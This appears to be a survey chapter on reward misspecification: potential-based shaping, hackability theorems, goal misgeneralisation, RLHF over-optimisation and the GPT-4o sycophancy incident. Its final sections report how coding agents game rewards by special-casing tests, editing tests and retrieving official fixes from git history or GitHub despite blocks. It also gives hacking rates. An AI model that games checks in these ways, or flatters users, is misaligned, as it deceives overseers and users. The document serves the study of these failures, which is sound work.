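γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Later terms cancel in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in the final state. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given state changes by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

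Without the factor γ, the bonus would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With a discount of γ = 0.99, moving right and then left would earn 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03, which would again give the agent a small incentive to loop.

The bonus also leaves advantages unchanged, because it lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s). It can still make learning easier. In the three-state chain, the optimal values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If Φ equals these values, moving right gives a shaped reward of 0 in every state, while moving left gives −0.19 from C and about −0.17 from B. A wrong move is then penalized immediately, before values have propagated back along the chain. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen's slides set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

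*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based reward shaping preserves optimal policies. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best, except multiplying the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

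Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this bonus makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start higher by Φ. The bonus therefore acts like a first guess about which states are good, which may limit how much it helps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although these rewards were easier to tune than ordinary shaping terms. The guarantee also covers only the bonus, so if the original reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the wrong best policy.

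### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Shaping adds to a correct reward. More often, designers never have the correct reward and need to know whether a proxy is close enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a strict standard. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

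A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the latter, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. The robot may skip the kitchen, but no increase in the proxy can make the owner worse off.

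A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3).

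The safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, when the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, the robot might clean the attic and the kitchen with probability 0.5 each. Lowering the attic's probability to 0.4 and raising the kitchen's to 0.7 increases the true return from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the proxy return from 0.5 to 0.4, so training on the proxy would favour the opposite change.

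Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or if one of the two is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies identically, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. Each non-trivial reward function therefore defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions coincide, the rewards are equivalent. Otherwise, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other.

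The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current step. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. The environment's dynamics can otherwise be anything.

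Training may reach only some policies, but the theorem still holds if those are all the policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or all the nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. It does not hold for a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has a useful unhackable proxy. Their proof changes the reward gradually until two policies that it ranked differently tie, and stops before any pair swaps places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof works only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

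Neural network policies may also fall outside the theorem. A network with far fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs can represent only a low-dimensional subset of all policies, which need not contain an open set. The theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets without an open subset and fails for others.

A stronger version of the reply is that the theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, not how likely training is to move from one to the other or how much true return the move would lose. Skalse and colleagues accept this and call their definition arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training would be unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small losses or weighting pairs of policies by how likely training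 is to encounter them. The weighting would require a theory of the path training takes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, it calls the proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy earns a true return of at least 2, so that proxy is not hackable. A robot can maximise the attic-only proxy by cleaning only the attic, for a true return of 1, so that proxy is hackable. Whether a proxy counts as hackable therefore depends on which reference policy the designer picks.

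*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the strict definition to agents that train in a learned model of their environment, like the one that stopped the fireballs. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, and even on a finite set, a useful unexploitable model is not generally guaranteed to exist.

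### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether training actually finds the bad policies. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To make the agents more or less capable, they mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

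The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at some network size, because the larger agents behaved in a qualitatively different way.

In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted a short average commute, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second. If the eleventh car merges and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others stay at 30, the average is 27.3. Stopping therefore earns more reward, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

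In the pandemic task, the proxy combined public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before obvious signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but would have been politically unpopular.

True reward fell with one of the four proxies that weighted the right goals wrongly, three of the four that measured a different quantity, and the only one that measured too small an area. These are too few cases to establish that some kinds of flaw do more harm than others. Greater capability also helped in some cases. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, and the larger agents flew better, which raised the true score as well. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

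Pan and colleagues made the proxies flawed on purpose, so five out of nine doesn't measure how often reward hacking occurs in general. Their more general result is that reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated in most cases. A proxy can therefore look safe in tests on weaker agents shortly before it fails. Unlike in policy collapse, the training reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. Pan and colleagues propose comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate performance to flag unusual behaviour, and they published data for testing such detectors.

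### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A correct reward does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and obstacles. Its only reward is 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

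The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to move right.

During training, the coin was always at the end of the level and reaching it ended the episode, so rewarding the agent for reaching the end would have produced exactly the same rewards. More training on the same levels could not have separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end. Which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to learn.

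The success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the training levels helped much more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze task where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

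Two other tests show that the learned goal need not be a place. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and the reverse in testing. The agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

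To tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable the agent's behaviour in the new situation would be if it were optimising some reward and if it were following an arbitrary rule. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent gets a low score on the intended reward and its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation. They computed these probabilities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on further experiments, which supported the goal "move right" over "move to the wall".

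### Sorting the hard cases

Pan and colleagues mention Atari agents that loop to collect a small repeated reward although a better strategy exists. The CoastRunners agent also looped, but its loop earned more than finishing the race. The Atari agents would have earned more by playing on, so their training also failed to optimise the reward. Comparing the two strategies under the reward used in training shows whether better training would remove the loop.

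The test for reward tampering is whether the same reference behaviour gets a different score after the agent acts. If a model rewrites its reward code, an answer that used to fail now gets full marks. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera was reward hacking, because it left the raters and the camera unchanged, and a real grasp would still get the same rating as before. If the agent had turned the camera away, that would have been tampering.

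The boundary is less clear when a system can change people's preferences. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Its ratings rise, but this could be because the directions improved or because the users' preferences changed. Asking people to rate the same trips before and after using the system would help separate these explanations, provided a comparison group without the nudges was used to measure how much preferences drift anyway. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

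Whether CoinRun counts as specification gaming depends on the definition. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition always putting the coin at the end was a specification mistake. A narrower test applies the unchanged training reward to the new behaviour. An agent that runs past the coin gets 0, so the reward is correct and training on more varied levels can correct the agent. The boat in the lagoon gets a high score on any track where targets reappear quickly enough, so training on more such tracks would only reinforce the circling.

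## Over-optimising a learned reward

A simple program can compute the score in a game, but not whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful. People can judge this, and most find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one consistently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from these choices. Over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, means continuing to train against this learned reward after true quality stops improving.

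### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A reward model R, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict these choices.
3. The policy trains to get high scores from R, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Step 2 usually assumes that the chance of preferring answer y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference between their scores:

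P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₂) − R(y₁)))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice. If the scores are 1 and 0, the formula predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first answer. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. In the second case, the gradient moves the scores closer together. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the prediction or the loss.

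For step 3, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual reward as

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence from π₀. The policy that maximises the total multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

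Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers has a feature that R overrates by 5 points, and all answers are otherwise equally good. The optimal policy uses the feature in 13% of its answers if β is 1, and 96% if β is 0.5.

Training tends to find such errors because the comparisons come from the starting policy and so include few of the answers it rarely gives. R's scores for those answers are therefore unreliable, and if a score is too high, training makes that kind of answer common. The highest-scoring answers also tend to have scores that are too high, as with the maximum of noisy Q-values. Trying those answers does not expose the error, because the only reward comes from R.

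### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy alone and used the gold model to score its answers.

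They used two methods: PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. Past that point the policy is worse than it was before training, even though its proxy score may still be rising. With the same coefficients, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 1 and returns to zero at d = 2. The fitted coefficients differ between the two methods.

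Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it against new data up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the true reward peaked, and the peak was higher. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but making four passes over the same data did not.

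Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited some flawed rewards more. Here, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The gold score also rose and then fell in Wolf and colleagues' experiment with small open models, dropping below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. These experiments use a gold model in place of a person, so they leave out any gap between the answers people pick and the answers that are good for them.

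### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

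σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as in Gao's early results. After that, only more data can raise it. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

Tests of this formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992), much better than √M (0.803). Log M fit almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled answers, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. The formula also describes a ceiling and does not explain why the gold score falls after its peak.

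### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the law into four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy score. Suppose true quality is Gaussian with an average of 0, and the proxy score is quality plus independent Gaussian noise with an average of 0 and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected quality of 1. Expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score, at half the rate, so this kind of noise cannot explain the drop in gold scores.

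Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give very long answers high scores even where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the β term and the eventual fall in true reward.

In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but a policy can add length without adding information. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-era models too weak to do this and warned that the curves may not hold for stronger models.

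Formatting is one feature that current reward models overrate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained small policies whose answers came to contain about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers each. Deleting the headers and bold type, without changing any other character, lowered the reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations. Deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting all of this formatting lowered it by 0.49.

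### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, so it can fail to prevent rare answers with enormous reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the starting policy's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. In the second case, 99.999% of the answers have the same quality as before, yet the KL penalty is almost zero. If the starting probability were e⁻ᵗ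 instead, which is light-tailed, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. The fall in Gao's gold scores suggests that real reward errors do not meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality.

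The scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. The best token sequence found in a search for extreme scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them, and such policies can't exist if the reward has an upper limit.

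Even with light tails, the penalty may do little more than stop training early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner along the same curve of gold score against distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

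On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

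Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the user signal scores it 2 points above. Training favours the flattering answer once the user signal has more than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so it was a poor independent check. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have had the same problem, because the ratings favoured agreeable answers.

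OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says that several changes probably combined. It reports no test that removed only the user signal, so the size of that signal's effect is unknown.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this largely to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

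OpenAI had trained its Nerdy personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. OpenAI applied the signal only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. OpenAI then reused some model outputs as examples for supervised training, which probably reinforced the habit. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's verbal tics.

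OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. The evidence for the cause is strong but indirect, because OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the signal.

The KL penalty for such a habit would be very small. Raising the share of answers that mention goblins from 0.1% to 1% adds only about 0.014 nats to the KL divergence if nothing else changes.

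### Stopping early and checking more often

Ideally, training would stop when true quality peaks, but finding that peak requires a measure of true quality that the reward model was meant to replace. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough limit on KL divergence, though p is hard to measure. Developers can instead use a limited number of more reliable judgements during training.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested audits, in which a stronger judge checks a sample of answers and training penalises bad ones. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties raised judged quality, while rare audits with severe penalties barely changed it. The audits addressed features that the reward models could not verify, such as the specific details that policies learned to invent under one reward model.

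Wang and colleagues propose a check that takes less compute for developers who want to edit a reward model. They score samples from the current policy with the old and new reward models and measure how each feature, such as length, varies with the change in score. This predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

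Over the first 30 steps, the same method also ranked the edits correctly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. By step 200, the ranking of the team's artificial edits had reversed, but the ranking of real reward-model upgrades had held. Short trial runs can therefore favour the wrong edit. In two other cases, changing the reward made answers so long that many hit the length limit. This happened to 48% of answers with a higher reward for closing summaries and 30% with a lower reward for headers.

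### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this reduced over-optimisation in Gao's synthetic set-up. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

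σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to only 50.5%. Disagreement between the models does not reveal errors they share, such as overrating long answers equally. Afrin and Shihab proved that the models' own scores cannot identify such an error without outside information or further assumptions.

Recent results are mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training did little better than using the latest one, though it helped more with larger models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an ensemble of models from different families and a penalty on length each lowered judged quality below that of a policy trained without audits.

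### Collecting new comparisons

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then trains on the kinds of answer it has to score. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round, Gao's formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the peak of 1.36.

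Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, judged by a larger gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time worked best. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, which had already over-optimised, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new data.

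Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy changes its future reward model through its answers, which become training data. Standard training ignores this effect, so the policy can exploit an error and produce data that reinforces it. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

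One proposed remedy adds a correction to the reward. The practical version compares the scores from the last two versions of the reward model and lowers the reward for answers whose scores have just dropped. On 817 factual questions, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way tied 374 comparisons and won 54.6% of the rest. A version that could consult the model supplying the preference labels won 63.2%, so a large part of the possible gain still depended on access to better judgements.

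## Reward hacking in language models trained with reinforcement learning

Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they are still proxies because an answer can pass the tests without solving the problem.

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and three tests check that [1, 2] gives 3, [5] gives 5 and an empty list gives 0. One answer adds the numbers. Another returns 3 for the first list, 5 for the second and 0 for any other list, which programmers call special-casing. Both pass every test and earn a reward of 1, so GRPO makes both more likely. They differ only on untested lists such as [2, 2], for which the first function returns 4 and the second returns 0.

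A hidden test such as [2, 2] catches special-casing, but an agent that works on a computer has other ways to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists several for software tasks, including editing the tests, changing the test runner's settings, and finding a copy of the official solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces programming tasks that make hacking easy and compares ways of detecting it. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

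Training reinforces hacks most strongly on hard tasks. The choice between an honest attempt and a hack can be modeled as a two-armed bandit in which the model initially hacks in 1% of attempts and the hack always works. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the hack earns 0.95 more reward on average, and with exact gradients and a step size of 1, the share of hacks reaches 50% after about 60 updates. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the same change takes about 1,100 updates. Training can't reinforce a hack the model never tries, so the first hack has to come from exploration, pretraining or a hint.

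### Fixes left in the repository's history

Many software tasks for training come from real projects. Task builders usually take a bug that developers have since fixed, reset the code to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if its change passes hidden tests that fail on the old code (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). The project's Git history may still contain the fix, and an agent that finds it can copy the solution for full reward.

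The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned to retrieve the official fix during reinforcement learning. The Qwen team had removed the usual links to the project's later history before training, but in the later stages the agent found other routes to the fix, such as reconnecting its local copy to GitHub, where the project is hosted. The team kept network access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but it blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a download tool and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then read transcripts by hand and found that the hacking had effectively disappeared.

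The team plotted the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, during training with and without the blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve official fixes as it became more capable, so its score no longer measured programming skill alone. With the blocker, the agent learned to work longer on problems, raising the average number of turns per task from 50 to 130.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same behaviour. It found that the official SWE-bench files still contained the later fixes, and that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on uncleaned files tended to earn its reward by looking at those fixes. The team measured this by counting commands such as one that lists the project's full history. Gui treats that command as ordinary engineering practice, so the count can include legitimate work.

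Gui tested whether models still search for the answer when it isn't available. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents could read files but not change them, and they had no access to the network or to later project history. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models typically searched the project's history first, then git's internal storage, then the rest of the disk. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks, as the bandit calculation would predict.

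Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but the test cannot confirm this because it did not cover their training. Some of the commands counted in the test, such as listing installed packages, are also ordinary ways to explore an unfamiliar machine.

### How often models hack

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving it. METR does not think the models misunderstood what users wanted, because they disavowed cheating when asked and showed awareness that it went against users' intentions.

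*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects later results. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any public model tested with the same tools, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's skill. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

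Measured rates of reward hacking depend on what counts as a hack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search transcripts for such actions and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search can miss some.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that can be solved honestly but also offer a shortcut. In one task, the model has to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of data meant for the grader, which the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two calls. The benchmark records success and hacking separately, so an attempt can count as both correct and a hack.

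Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the original tasks.

| Model | Success, standard tasks | Hacking, standard tasks | Hacking, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
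| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable on its own, but the pattern across models is unlikely to be due to chance. Hacking also rose sharply when Thaman chained five steps together. The fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

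Gray Swan, an AI security company, published figures for newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all the models. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to hack many times a day. An agent with 100 opportunities a day and a hacking rate of 0.8% would hack at least once on 55% of days.

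### What reinforcement learning adds

Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning makes reward hacking more common. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training was mostly supervised, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. R1-Zero hacked more in all four families of tasks. Their later training also differs in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

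Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and a version with further reasoning training. In one of their eight settings, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but one file is empty and the check accepts any summary in the right format. A model counts as gaming the task if it invents a summary for the empty file without reporting the problem. Reasoning training raised the overall rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding tasks in training.

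Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They turned a set of small grid worlds into text so that a language model could play them, and trained four Qwen models with GRPO. Each world has a visible reward, which training optimises, and some also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both rewards.

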